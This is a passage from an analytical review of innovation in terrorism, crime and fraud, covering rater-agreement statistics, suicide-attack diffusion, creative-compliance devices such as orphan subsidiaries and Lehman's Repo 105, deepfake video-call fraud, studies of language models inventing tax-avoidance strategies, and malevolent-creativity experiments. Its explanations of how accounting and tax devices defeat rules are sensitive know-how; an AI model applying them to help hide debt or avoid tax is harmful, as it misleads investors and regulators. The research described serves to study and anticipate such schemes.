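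Ratings are worth using only if people who work separately give similar ones. Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose, to invent an example, that two raters each read 1,000 reports and each call 30 attacks novel, but they agree on only ten of those. They also agree that 950 attacks are not novel, so their overall agreement is 96 per cent, which sounds excellent. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

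κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03², or about 0.942, so kappa is about 0.31, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.7.

High agreement among raters doesn't prove that their ratings are right, because knowing how an attack turned out may bias them all in the same way. Raters can also disagree about which acts belong in the record. Lawfare, a national security publication, discusses whether coders should class an attack as terrorism when the attacker shows signs of both political extremism and mental illness.

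### Rarity and blunders

A simple way to score novelty is by rarity. Take an invented record of 10,000 attacks in which one pairing of weapon and target occurs 2,000 times and another occurs once. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the pairing's share, measured in bits:

| Pairing | Share of attacks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seen 2,000 times | 0.2 | 2.3 bits |
| Seen once | 0.0001 | 13.3 bits |

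Each extra bit means that the pairing is half as common.

The score depends heavily on how finely the coder divides the categories. If a coder splits the common pairing into ten equal subtypes, each has a share of 0.02 and scores 5.6 bits, although the attacks are the same. The score also depends on which attacks the coder counts. The first attack to use a method that 1,999 others later copy scores only 2.3 bits if the coder calculates rarity at the end of the period, but about 9.0 bits if it was the 500th attack in the record and the coder counts only attacks up to that date.

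Neither correction separates ingenuity from error. A pairing may occur only once because nobody else was clever enough to think of it or because everyone else could see that it wouldn't work, and it gets 13.3 bits either way. An unusual choice can also look clever until the defender responds. Hizballah adopted pagers as low-tech communication devices, and in September 2024 thousands of them exploded because Israel had planted explosives inside. Modern War Institute's *What the Hezbollah Pager Attack Reminds Us About the Logic and Risks* treats this as a terrorist innovation that backfired. A rarity score needs a separate measure of relevance, since the standard definition of creativity requires both.

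### Constraints and failure

Logan and colleagues measured novelty and relevance in a two-part study of constraints, using a large sample of coded attacks. The first part related both measures to weapons and targets, and the second examined how constraints inside and outside the group were reflected in attacks. Internal constraints, which would include a shortage of money or skill, were associated with novel tactics. But both internal and external constraints could lead to failure, which reduced an attack's relevance.

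The result partly supports Dass's claim that adversity breeds innovation, but it is a pattern in past attacks, so it cannot show that the constraint caused the novelty. Raters may also notice a shortage more easily when the attack went wrong.

Groups can also respond to a well-defended target by choosing an easier one. In *Older and Wiser*, Logan, Crayne and colleagues (2025) found that groups with more experienced leaders devoted a greater share of their attacks to soft targets, contrary to their expectations. Groups still led by their founders attacked hard targets at lower rates than other groups. Experience may therefore teach leaders to choose targets that don't require innovation.

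### Who adopted suicide attacks?

Coding single attacks shows little about why some groups adopt a new method and others do not. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz studied this question for suicide attacks, which Hizballah turned into a campaign in Lebanon in the early 1980s. Robert Pape had earlier studied only groups that used suicide attacks and concluded that foreign occupation was the main cause. Horowitz also included groups that did not use them.

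The records listed 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006, of which 50 had used suicide attacks. To exclude groups that barely existed, Horowitz kept only the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks, so more than four-fifths of established groups had not adopted a method that was well known and cheap.

Horowitz argues that suicide attacks cost little money but require an organisation to change how it recruits and trains, which is harder for older groups because their members have built careers on other skills. PIRA, for instance, judged its operations partly by whether its own volunteers came back safely. Among religious groups, the estimated probability of adopting suicide attacks was between 50 and 60 per cent in a group's first five years, 27 per cent at fifteen years and 15 per cent at twenty-two. For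 non-religious groups it was about 8 per cent at most, and age made no significant difference. Nationalist groups were no more likely to adopt suicide attacks than others, which counts against Pape's argument.

Contact between groups also mattered. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon, most of them members of Hamas, and some apparently trained there with Hizballah. Al-Qaeda sent men to learn from Hizballah before the 1998 embassy bombings, despite their religious differences. Nearly every adopter had a link to an earlier one. Horowitz acknowledges that some groups may have decided to adopt before looking for teachers, but argues that their need for teachers shows how much they had to learn.

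The age result is less secure than it looks. Horowitz measured every group's age from its founding to 2006, so a fifteen-year-old group is one founded in 1991. The falling percentages therefore compare groups founded at different times, rather than tracking groups as they age. A group founded in 2003 was young, but it also began when suicide attacks were already popular. Horowitz replies that adopters tended to be young even in the 1980s and 1990s, which supports the age result, though there were few adopters in those decades.

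Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalysed the case and found no support for the theory after correcting what they saw as flaws in the research design. They found that groups fighting states with very powerful conventional forces were more likely to use suicide attacks. In an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, they also argued that a group's size is a better measure of its flexibility than its age. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* argues that the method spreads where a collectivist culture makes it acceptable. Horowitz's finding that contact between groups matters is compatible with all these accounts and is probably his safest.

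### Mostly imitation

Horowitz's adopters innovated only in the sense that the method was new to them. Under a definition from Adam Dolnik, quoted by Lampe and colleagues, this is innovation if the group had not used or considered the method before. In *Terrorist Innovation*, Dolnik calls such copying and adapting "evolutionary" rather than "revolutionary" innovation.

In *Innovation and Learning in Terrorist Organizations*, Hayden (2013) tries to explain why most terrorist groups innovate surprisingly little. Security analysts often describe these groups as complex adaptive systems, networks whose many interacting members adjust to their surroundings without central control, and such systems tend to innovate. Hayden argues that secrecy limits the flow of ideas from outside, and that the need for visible successes makes a group unwilling to risk failure. A method that works attracts support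 and gives the group practice, which encourages the group to use it again. Success also leads the defender to protect the target, but the group has to change only if this protection improves faster than its own skill.

The argument fits the evidence that groups keep to familiar weapons and targets. But Hayden mostly illustrates it with trends and a table that classifies groups by structure and level of innovation, and he concedes that the data are not conclusive. More than half of the attacks that Lampe and colleagues examined had no known perpetrator, so it is hard to tell how often any one group changes its methods.

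*Violent Extremist Innovation* (2021), a report by ICSR, a London research centre on radicalisation, describes terrorists as "constantly innovating to circumvent the state", which seems to contradict Hayden. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as innovation. ICSR finds that jihadists tend to use new tactics first in war zones or fragile states, and one of its two case studies is vehicle-ramming. A tactic that spreads from such places can surprise one country after another, even though its later users are all imitating earlier attackers.

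### The ingenuity fallacy

The criminologist Marcus Felson makes a similar point about ordinary crime. He calls the belief that crime usually takes cleverness the "ingenuity fallacy". In *Crime and Everyday Life*, Felson and Eckert blame the fallacy on the media, which publicise the most elaborate cases. They write that most murders result from a "stupid little quarrel". Of some 17,250 murders in the United States in 2016, they count about 11,000 shootings, 11 known poisonings and one known death by explosives.

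Collier and Clayton (2022) argue in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that even computer crime is mostly not innovative. They describe a 17-year-old in England who set up a fake gift-voucher website and paid for advertisements to attract customers. The police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton call it run-of-the-mill. When teenagers broke into the internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company said that the criminals were very smart, although they used a type of attack that had existed since before they were born. The regulator later fined TalkTalk £400,000 for failing to take basic precautions.

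Nearly everyone involved gains from such exaggeration. The victim looks less negligent, and the police have an excuse if they catch no one and get more credit if they catch someone. Security companies can use it to sell their products. Collier and Clayton think very few people devise new attacks.

Official records can overstate criminal innovation. The share of American fraud cases in which courts found "sophisticated means" rose from 2.9 per cent in 2005 to 11.7 per cent in 2013, but the legal scholar Miriam Baer attributes the rise to courts applying a looser standard. Crime records may also understate ingenuity, because a clever fraud or theft is more likely to go unnoticed. Felson's claim is safest for murders and burglaries, which somebody usually discovers.

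### Do rare innovations cause most of the harm?

A small share of crimes or terrorist attacks may still cause much of the damage. In Pape's figures for 1980 to 2001, which Horowitz cites, suicide attacks made up 3 per cent of terrorist attacks but caused almost 48 per cent of the deaths. They killed about thirty times as many people per attack as other methods did.

Most of those attacks, however, repeated existing methods. The figures show that an innovation can become very harmful once many groups have copied it, but they don't show that novel attacks are the deadliest. They also suggest that some methods keep working long after they are no longer new.

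Lampe and colleagues found that, among attacks by known groups, novel ones killed 55 per cent more people and wounded 78 per cent more than other attacks of the same type, against the same type of target, in the same region and year. Novel attacks were no more likely to succeed. Without adjustment for these factors, novelty had practically no correlation with the number killed. Novel attacks were 4 per cent of this sample, so even if each killed 55 per cent more people than other attacks, they would account for only about 6 per cent of the deaths.

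That is far from most of the harm, but the period begins after the attacks of September 11, 2001. When one attack can kill thousands, an average over twelve years is a poor guide to the worst case. The reply to Felson and Hayden is therefore strongest for a few extreme events, which large records also describe least well.

### Plans that never became attacks

Attack records mostly leave out plans that the police stopped or the plotters gave up. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) call this loss "plot attrition" and argue that it makes completed attacks an imperfect measure of terrorist activity.

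Leaving out plans that collapsed could bias estimates of innovation in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists make 1,000 plans, of which 100 are novel. If 70 per cent of the novel plans and 30 per cent of the familiar ones collapse, the record will contain 30 novel attacks and 630 familiar ones, so the novel share will appear to be 4.5 per cent instead of 10 per cent. If the rates are reversed, the record will contain 70 novel attacks and 270 familiar ones, a novel share of 20.6 per cent. Novel plans might collapse more often because they take longer and involve more people, or less often because the police are not looking for them.

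The same gap affects the finding that novel attacks succeed as often as others, because that finding covers only plans that reached an attempt. For example, a database can list Yousef's trial bombings for the Manila airliner plot as fairly ordinary attacks, but not the much larger plan they were meant to test.

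## Fraud, creative accounting and creative compliance

Researchers cannot count schemes to mislead investors or avoid taxes the way they count terrorist attacks, because many schemes go unnoticed. The best evidence comes from official inquiries into a few failed companies, police statements, and interviews with lawyers and accountants. These sources describe some schemes in great detail but cannot show how common such schemes are.

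### Deceiving people or satisfying rules

*Consumer Fraud* (2023) uses Button and Cross's definition of fraud as the use of deception to gain a financial advantage. The Police Foundation (2010) summarises the three ways of committing fraud under Britain's Fraud Act 2006 as making a false representation, failing to disclose information and abusing a position, the last two of which need not involve a lie.

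Creative accounting means producing accounts that mislead readers but may comply with accounting rules. Creative compliance is the broader practice of satisfying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The sociologist Doreen McBarnet studied both practices, partly with Christopher Whelan, by interviewing lawyers, accountants, regulators and business people.

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes four responses to a tax bill. People may pay willingly, pay while complaining, break the law by hiding the money, or have lawyers repackage their affairs so that the tax doesn't apply. Only the last is creative compliance. For example, when the British government proposed a sales tax on heating fuel, some institutions, including student residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company could reclaim the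 tax on the fuel, and it sold the hot water back to the institution free of tax.

The legality of such an arrangement remains uncertain until a court decides, and often nobody takes it to court. If a court rejects it, the taxpayer usually owes the tax but escapes the stigma of fraud, which is why McBarnet describes creative compliance as a kind of "fraud insurance". The categories can also overlap, as when a company uses a lawful device to improve its figures and then deceives people about having used it.

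### How a precise rule fails

The "orphan subsidiary", which well-known British companies used in the 1980s, shows how creative compliance works:

1. *Legislators draw a precise line.* A parent company had to include its subsidiaries in its accounts. The Companies Act 1985 defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity capital or controlled who sat on the board.
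2. *Advisers design something just outside the line.* The parent and its bank each took half the shares and appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each. If each side appointed three directors, the parent had six votes and the bank three.
3. *An expert certifies the form.* Companies backed such arrangements with opinions from leading barristers, which gave them an answer if a regulator objected.
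4. *The rule's purpose is defeated.* The parent could put heavy borrowing or a risky venture into a company it controlled and leave the debts and losses out of its own accounts.

Investors, lenders and the parent's managers all relied on those accounts. Banks often lend on condition that a company's total debt stays below a limit, and managers' pay may depend on reported profit, so one device could defeat several controls at once.

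### Repo 105

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers used the same approach on a much larger scale before it went bankrupt in September 2008. The bankruptcy court's examiner devoted a whole volume of *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) to a device that Lehman called "Repo 105". He found that the device had created a "materially misleading picture" of the bank's finances.

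A repo, or repurchase agreement, is a short-term loan in the form of a sale. A bank sells securities, such as government bonds, for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat this as borrowing, so the bank keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records the debt.

An American accounting standard, SFAS 140, allowed a bank to record a repo as a sale only if it had given up control of the securities. A bank kept control if the cash it received would pay for substantially all of the cost of replacing them. The standard said that this test required judgment, but it added that deals with collateral worth between 98 and 102 per cent of the cash typically met it. Lehman therefore handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 it borrowed, and reasoned that $100 was too little to replace them. (With shares it used $108, and called the device Repo 108.)

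Lehman also needed a legal opinion that the deal was a true sale, but it could not find an American firm that would give one. The London firm Linklaters gave Lehman's European subsidiary an opinion under English law, so the American parts of the bank sent their securities to London and did the deals from there.

The table shows the effect of borrowing $100 on Lehman's balance sheet:

| Change in | Ordinary repo | Repo 105 | Repo 105, once the cash has repaid other debts |
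|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | 0 | −$105 | −$105 |
| Cash | +$100 | +$100 | 0 |
| Value of the right to buy the securities back | 0 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Total assets | +$100 | 0 | −$100 |
| Total debts | +$100 | 0 | −$100 |

The $5 appears because Lehman would later pay $100 for securities worth $105. If Lehman had repaid other debts with cash from an ordinary repo, both totals would have ended where they started. With Repo 105, the bank looked $100 smaller although it still owed the money. Lehman mostly did these deals just before the end of a quarter, when it had to report its figures, and bought the securities back a few days into the next one.

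Investors were then watching Lehman's net leverage, which is its assets (with some exclusions) divided by its tangible equity, roughly the owners' stake. High leverage means that a small fall in the value of the assets can wipe out the owners' money. Valukas compared the reported ratio with what it would have been without the device:

| Quarter's end | Amount removed | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
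|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In May 2008 Repo 105 made the bank's net assets look about 13 per cent smaller than they were (1.8 ÷ 13.9). In its papers, Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, treated a change of 0.1 in the leverage ratio as big enough to matter, and this change was eighteen times as large. But Repo 105 explains little of the fall in reported leverage over those six months, which was 4.0 and would have been 3.9 without it. Lehman hid how high its leverage still was at the end of each quarter.

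Lehman could have borrowed more cheaply through ordinary repos, using the same securities and mostly the same lenders. Valukas concluded that Repo 105 had no business purpose other than improving the published figures. Some of Lehman's own staff thought so too. One called it "window-dressing", and Bart McDade, who later became the bank's president, wrote that it was "another drug we r on". At the start of 2008 the bank had an internal limit of $25 billion on these deals, which it later exceeded by about $25 billion.

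Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140, because the answer did not affect the main complaint. Lehman had told investors that it treated all its repos as loans, and it never disclosed that Repo 105 was an exception. Its directors, the rating agencies and government regulators did not know either. Valukas found enough evidence to support legal claims against several executives and the auditor, but he did not find that they were liable.

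Lehman had introduced Repo 105 in about 2001, so its $50 billion use in one quarter of 2008 applied an old idea on a very large scale. Lehman's staff believed that rival banks had used something similar and stopped, though Valukas did not check this.

### Enron's special purpose entities

Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, moved debts and losses into special purpose entities, which are separate companies or partnerships designed to count as legally independent of the company that sets them up. Enron could leave an entity's debts out of its own accounts even if it might later have to pay them.

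McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, argues that many of Enron's devices were standard business practice. Investment banks designed similar ones for their clients and sometimes acted as the independent outsider that the rules required. One department of a bank might sell a client a device for hiding debt while another lent to the same client on condition that its debt stayed low. At a meeting of American bond traders in 2002, someone asked the country's chief financial regulator how to help the market tell "what we do" from "what Enron did", and he had no ready answer.

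Courts convicted some of Enron's executives of fraud, but McBarnet thinks the company was able to mislead the market fairly effectively without fraud. The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010) compared Lehman's Repo 105 to Enron's "Nigerian barges", a supposed sale of floating power stations that Enron had allegedly promised to reverse. Both disputes were about whether a transaction counts as a sale if the seller has agreed to reverse it.

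### An old template and a new means

For Cropley and Cropley, a con artist who devises a new way to defraud an organisation shows "effective novelty". The new method has to get the money and keep the con artist out of prison. Many fraudsters instead do this with a method that others have used for generations.

The best-known example is the Ponzi scheme, named after Charles Ponzi, who ran one in Boston in 1920. The organiser pays early investors with money from later ones and calls the payments profit. Duke University's *Typologies of Fraud* lists such payments as "bait" and connects them with people's tendency to judge what is likely by recent, memorable experience. For example, an investor who received a dividend last month expects another.

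The scheme has a built-in limit. Suppose an organiser collects $100,000, promises 50 per cent profit after one round and keeps nothing. If every investor then withdraws the full amount promised, the second round must bring in $150,000, the third $225,000 and the eleventh about $5.8 million. The scheme lasts much longer if investors leave their supposed profits in it, so a good reputation helps the organiser both to attract new money and to discourage withdrawals.

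Ponzi schemes are a poor fit for the idea of the decay of novelty. The method has been public for a century and still works, because knowing the method doesn't tell investors whether a particular fund uses it. To find out, someone has to check that the investments exist. In the functional model, a new Ponzi scheme is a routine product, however much money it takes from investors.

Fraudsters carried out an old deception against the engineering firm Arup with a new tool, deepfakes, which are images and voices that AI software makes to resemble real people. In January 2024 an employee in the firm's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from its chief financial officer in Britain, asking for confidential payments. The employee then joined a video conference with people who seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational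 loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), police said that everyone else on the call was an impersonation. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but went on to send $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

Fraudsters had long pretended to be company bosses who needed a payment made, but the staged meeting was new. The South China Morning Post reports that Hong Kong police had never encountered one before. It got around a sensible precaution, since seeing and hearing the boss would once have been a good way to check a suspicious message. In the functional model's terms, the staged meeting was a competing solution.

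The fraud was also less sophisticated than it sounds. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, says that police believed the meeting was a recording. The fake officer gave instructions, ended the call on a pretext and continued by text message. A direct question might have exposed it, and police now advise people to ask one or telephone the person separately.

Fraudsters have continued to use the method despite that advice. In May 2024, less than four months after police had publicised the first case, a fake chief financial officer persuaded an employee of another company in Hong Kong to send nearly HK$4 million after a video call. Singapore Police Force's *Footage from Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes the same kind of staged meeting in a new setting, with fake officials, closing remarks by a deepfake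 of the prime minister and a bogus lawyer who asked for money afterwards.

A famous case can also make a method seem more common than it is. By the end of May 2024, Hong Kong police had received only three reports of fraud involving deepfakes since they began counting in 2023, although the legislator who raised the question cited a study that reported a tenfold rise in a year. The two figures probably measure different things, since police count only reported cases and a study of attempted frauds may include many that failed.

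### Creative in the same sense?

The first company to use an orphan subsidiary did something new that served its purpose, so it was creative by the standard definition, just as an inventive attacker is. Later users copied the idea, and banks sold the same devices to many clients. One bank's head of compliance told McBarnet that bank salesmen pressured young directors by saying that everyone else was doing it. Much financial "ingenuity" is therefore imitation, as criminologists who warn of an ingenuity fallacy would expect.

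It is less clear whether the creativity is malevolent. Malevolent creativity requires an intention to harm, while a company that avoids tax wants to keep its money and may not think about who loses. Cropley and Cropley also quote a wider definition by James, Clark and Cropanzano, which includes creativity meant to "achieve unfair or undeserved advantage". That would cover creative compliance if people could agree on what is unfair. Intention does not separate fraud from creative compliance very well, since most fraudsters want money too and the victim's loss is how they get it.

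A more useful test is whether the method would still work if the other side knew everything about it. Fraud fails this test, since Arup's employee would have sent nothing to people he knew were impostors. The boiler scheme passes, because the tax office could know every detail and still have no power to collect the tax. Repo 105 looks like creative compliance in form but fails the test, because investors who knew about the deals could have added the $50 billion back. Lehman's financial controller, Martin Kelly, warned two chief financial officers that the bank's reputation would be at risk if the public learned of the deals.

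Creative compliance also differs from an attack by this test. A taxpayer whose scheme is exposed may lose nothing until the law changes or a court rules against it. In Boden's terms, creative compliance is mostly exploratory, because it finds something the existing rules already allow.

### Rules, principles and certainty

The defender's simplest reply is to write another precise rule, but advisers can see from each new rule exactly what to avoid. British employers did not have to pay national insurance, a tax on wages, on bonuses paid in shares. When legislators extended the tax to bonuses paid in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, some employers began paying them in fine wine, which was easy to sell but not traded on such an exchange.

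McBarnet describes several broader remedies that regulators and courts have tried:

- *Principles.* A British accounting standard, FRS 5, required companies to report the substance of their transactions and not just the legal form.
- *Broader definitions.* The Companies Act 1989 defined a subsidiary mainly by whether the parent actually exercised a dominant influence over it, so the arrangement of shares and votes mattered less.
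- *Overriding duties.* British directors had to depart from a specific rule if following it would prevent the accounts from giving "a true and fair view".
- *Anti-avoidance doctrines.* British judges in the 1980s began to look through a chain of artificial steps to its overall effect. Australia has a general anti-avoidance rule in its tax law.

A broad principle is harder to design around because advisers cannot be sure of its limits. But it tends to turn back into precise rules, because companies ask for guidance and then treat the examples in it as new limits. Court judgments have the same effect. In the Ramsay case, which established the British doctrine, judges remarked that the taxpayer's transactions had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Designers of later schemes added a business purpose, recorded it carefully in the minutes and spread the steps over a longer period.

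SFAS 140 is another example. It required a judgment about whether a bank had kept control of its securities, and the figures of 98 and 102 per cent only illustrated typical cases. Lehman treated them as a boundary and chose 105 per cent. A broad definition can fail in a similar way. After the 1989 Act, pairs of companies set up joint ventures in which each owned half, and claimed that neither controlled them, so the debts appeared in neither company's accounts.

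A successful prosecution can make creative compliance easier to defend. In 1981 British prosecutors won convictions against directors of Argyll for including in its accounts a company that it had not yet fully acquired. The directors argued that they already controlled the company in substance. The government then stressed that companies must follow the legal definitions. Others used the case to argue that they were legally obliged to leave orphan subsidiaries out of their accounts.

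Critics usually object that broad principles make the law uncertain. A precise rule lets a company work out what it owes before it acts, whereas under a vague one it may learn only afterwards, when an official or a judge decides that the arrangement defeated the law's purpose. Critics add that this gives officials too much power, and that honest businesses face the same uncertainty as avoiders. British lawyers' and accountants' bodies made these complaints about the new tax doctrine, and similar complaints helped delay FRS 5 for nine years.

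McBarnet accepts that the concern is genuine, but replies that regulators turned to principles because companies had abused the precise rules. McBarnet also suggests that uncertainty may be useful, since a company that can't tell exactly what a principle forbids may act more cautiously.

There is little evidence for that deterrent effect. By 2001 the panel that enforced the British accounting rules had never used the "true and fair" duty against creative compliance, and had used FRS 5 only once, against a small company. McBarnet thinks it more likely that the panel was cautious than that companies had become more careful, because losing a case would have shown how weak the panel's powers were, and many companies were still using aggressive devices. If officials are afraid to apply a principle, its uncertainty does little good and still has most of its drawbacks.

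McBarnet concludes that attitudes must change as well as laws, because people who treat the law as "material to be worked on" will treat any new wording the same way. That may be true, but McBarnet's interviews show the attitude more clearly than they show how a government could change it.

### Using AI to find loopholes

Loopholes are in some ways easier for a defender to anticipate than attacks, because loopholes depend on a published text that anyone can search. Cropley and Cropley quote the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who asked how people can choose counter-measures if they don't know the real threats. A government that found a loophole before taxpayers did could close it without losing any revenue.

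Shelter Check is a project by Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme that aims to use AI to find tax-avoidance strategies "before tax accountants and lawyers do", as they wrote in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023). The system would have to read the law, invent a strategy and judge whether it would work.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on all three abilities. They reconstructed 36 known American tax strategies from public sources, and each took a specialist at least nine hours. They classed 21 as "legal cleverness", meaning that the taxpayer used the wording of the law to avoid tax entirely. Most of the others only postponed the tax.

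To test whether two models could invent tax strategies, researchers gave them the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal of each known strategy, but none of its steps. A tax expert then graded the answers from 0 to 3. The top grade meant that the strategy worked under the law supplied and made basic commercial sense, even if it differed from the known one. OpenAI's o1-preview received the top grade for 11 of its 36 answers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 for 7.

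One of o1-preview's successful strategies appears to be new. It would assign most of the loss from a pair of opposite bets to a taxpayer and most of the matching gain to other people. The researchers searched court decisions and tax documents and found nothing like it. They note that, like all new tax strategies, it uses existing legal components in unexpected ways, which makes it a recombination.

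The result is impressive, but tax advisers keep their plans secret, so a search of public documents cannot rule out that someone had already thought of the strategy. A court might also disagree with the expert's grade. The researchers had already picked out the few relevant legal provisions from hundreds of thousands of pages, so the model did not have to find the weak point by itself.

The models had more trouble judging strategies than inventing them. The researchers altered one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy would certainly fail, then asked the models whether the result was at least arguable under the law. That standard matters because an American taxpayer who discloses an arguable strategy can usually avoid penalties even if it later fails in court. An expert would have rejected all 36. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude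 4 accepted 20. When the models graded whole strategies, their marks correlated only moderately with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48). A tax agency that relied on them would have to pay experts to discard many false leads.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and those available at the end of 2026 are much more capable, so the scores are better evidence of what was already possible than of current limits. The study also did not measure uplift, since it did not compare advisers with and without an AI system.

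In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) translated some tax rules into code and let simulated taxpayers try the moves the rules allowed. An unusually profitable series of moves may point to a loophole. The program follows the coded rules exactly, so it should be less prone than a language model to accept a scheme that breaks them. But translating law into code is slow and expensive, and the translators have to settle the ambiguities that creative compliance often exploits.

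The same tools could help tax advisers as much as tax agencies. For this reason, Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only 5 of their 36 strategies, though they gave the whole set to researchers at the American tax agency. The government can, however, search a bill for loopholes before enacting it. Two of the 36 strategies exploited flaws in the wording of the 2017 American tax act, and a search of the draft might have caught them. Once a law is in force, taxpayers can use a loophole as soon as an adviser finds it, while the government may need months or years to pass an amendment.

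## Experiments on harmful idea generation, with and without AI

Unlike the study of AI and tax strategies, some psychological experiments on harmful ideas compare people with and without an AI system. The harm in these experiments rarely goes beyond a prank or petty revenge.

### How psychologists measure harmful ideas

The usual method is to describe an injustice and ask participants how they would get even. In one scene from the Malevolent Creativity Test, a neighbour promises money for help renovating a flat, then insists afterwards that the helper imagined the offer. In another, a colleague steals food from the office fridge. Participants normally have three minutes per scene to think of original ways to take revenge. Raters score each idea for malevolence and originality. A participant's total is the number of harmful ideas that are at least moderately original, so an obvious one such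 as punching the neighbour would not count.

Other tests do not ask for harmful ideas. For example, a researcher may ask for unusual uses for a brick and count the answers that turn it into a weapon. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* describes two drawbacks of this method. People rarely think of hurting anyone when the task involves only an object, and someone who lists many uses may include a weapon just by being thorough. Telling participants to come up with harmful ideas produces enough of them to study.

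The main strength of laboratory tests is that researchers can change the situation and see how this affects people's ideas. In one experiment reviewed in the same paper, researchers made randomly chosen participants feel socially excluded. Those participants then scored higher on a revenge task, even though their targets had nothing to do with the exclusion. Because the participants were chosen at random, this is good evidence that circumstances as well as personality affect how readily people think of original ways to cause harm.

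Ethical limits keep the tasks mild. An ethics committee could hardly let volunteers plan a bombing in detail, because planning it might distress them and a good plan would be dangerous to keep, let alone publish. Tasks about petty revenge avoid both problems, but some participants refuse even these and write instead that they would talk to the neighbour or should have got the promise in writing.

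### Are convicted criminals better at it?

If crime rewards harmful creativity, convicted criminals might do well on such a test. In *Criminal Genius or Everyday Villain?* (2024), Perchtold-Stefan, Szabó and colleagues compared 140 inmates of a maximum-security prison in Oradea, Romania, with 122 police officers who worked in or around it and 106 members of the public, all of them men. The men answered a questionnaire about their everyday behaviour and gave one idea for revenge in each of six scenes.

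| Average result | Prisoners | Police officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported malevolent creativity (0 to 52) | 9.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Scenes answered with a harmful idea | 42% | 47% | 43% |
| Harmful and original ideas (0 to 6), among those who gave any harmful idea | 0.95 | 1.46 | 1.06 |

Prisoners reported more malevolent creativity than police officers did, but the difference between prisoners and the public narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups were about equally willing to think up revenge, and 22.6 per cent of the men refused to do so in all six scenes. Among the rest, prisoners came up with fewer ideas that were both harmful and original than police officers did. That difference was small and was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for age and education.

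*Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* cites the result as showing that police officers outperformed inmates, and suggests that the officers had picked up ideas by watching criminals. But the officers also had much more schooling, and that alone may explain the difference.

Prisoners convicted of deception or bribery reported less malevolent creativity than thieves and scored below drug offenders on the test. These results are unexpected because Cropley and Cropley find creative crime most readily in fraud. However, only 11 of these prisoners took the test, too few to support any conclusion about fraudsters.

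The study is a useful check on the idea of the criminal genius, but its prison sample leaves out offenders who haven't been caught, such as a swindler whose method still works. Devising revenge on an inconsiderate roommate may also have little to do with the skills a burglar or forger uses. Police officers who fill in a questionnaire at the prison where they work have good reason not to admit to inventing new ways to punish people. Among the prisoners, the group that matters most, questionnaire and test scores had a correlation of only 0.08, so it is unclear whether the two measure the same thing.

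### Does creative thinking lead to cheating?

In *The Dark Side of Creativity*, Gino and Ariely (2012) argued that creativity itself makes people behave worse. They reasoned that people want to profit from cheating and still think well of themselves, and that creative people are better at inventing excuses. They mentioned that creativity might also help people find loopholes, citing McBarnet's work on creative compliance, but they tested only the explanation about excuses.

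In the first experiment, 97 students filled in questionnaires about their creativity and later did three tasks in which they could cheat for money. Students with more creative personalities cheated more, while intelligence made no significant difference. In the second, 111 students rearranged jumbled words into sentences. Some were given many sentences with words such as "original" and "novel", meant to put them in a creative frame of mind. All the students then solved number puzzles and reported their own scores for payment. Of those given the creative words, 49 per cent exaggerated their scores, compared with 27 per cent of the others.

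A third experiment tested this explanation by having 145 participants roll a die in private and paying them more for reporting a higher number. Some could roll only once, while others could roll several times, supposedly to check the die, though only the first roll counted. The creative words raised the reported numbers most clearly among participants who could roll only once. Gino and Ariely reasoned that extra rolls gave everyone a ready excuse for reporting a better number, so creativity was less of an advantage.

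Gino and Scott Wiltermuth argued in 2014 that cheating, in turn, makes people more creative. In one of their experiments, 178 online participants could lie about a virtual coin toss and then had a minute to list uses for a newspaper. Cheaters listed 8.3 uses on average, and the others listed 6.5. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper in July 2023 at Harvard University's request (Fortune, 2023).

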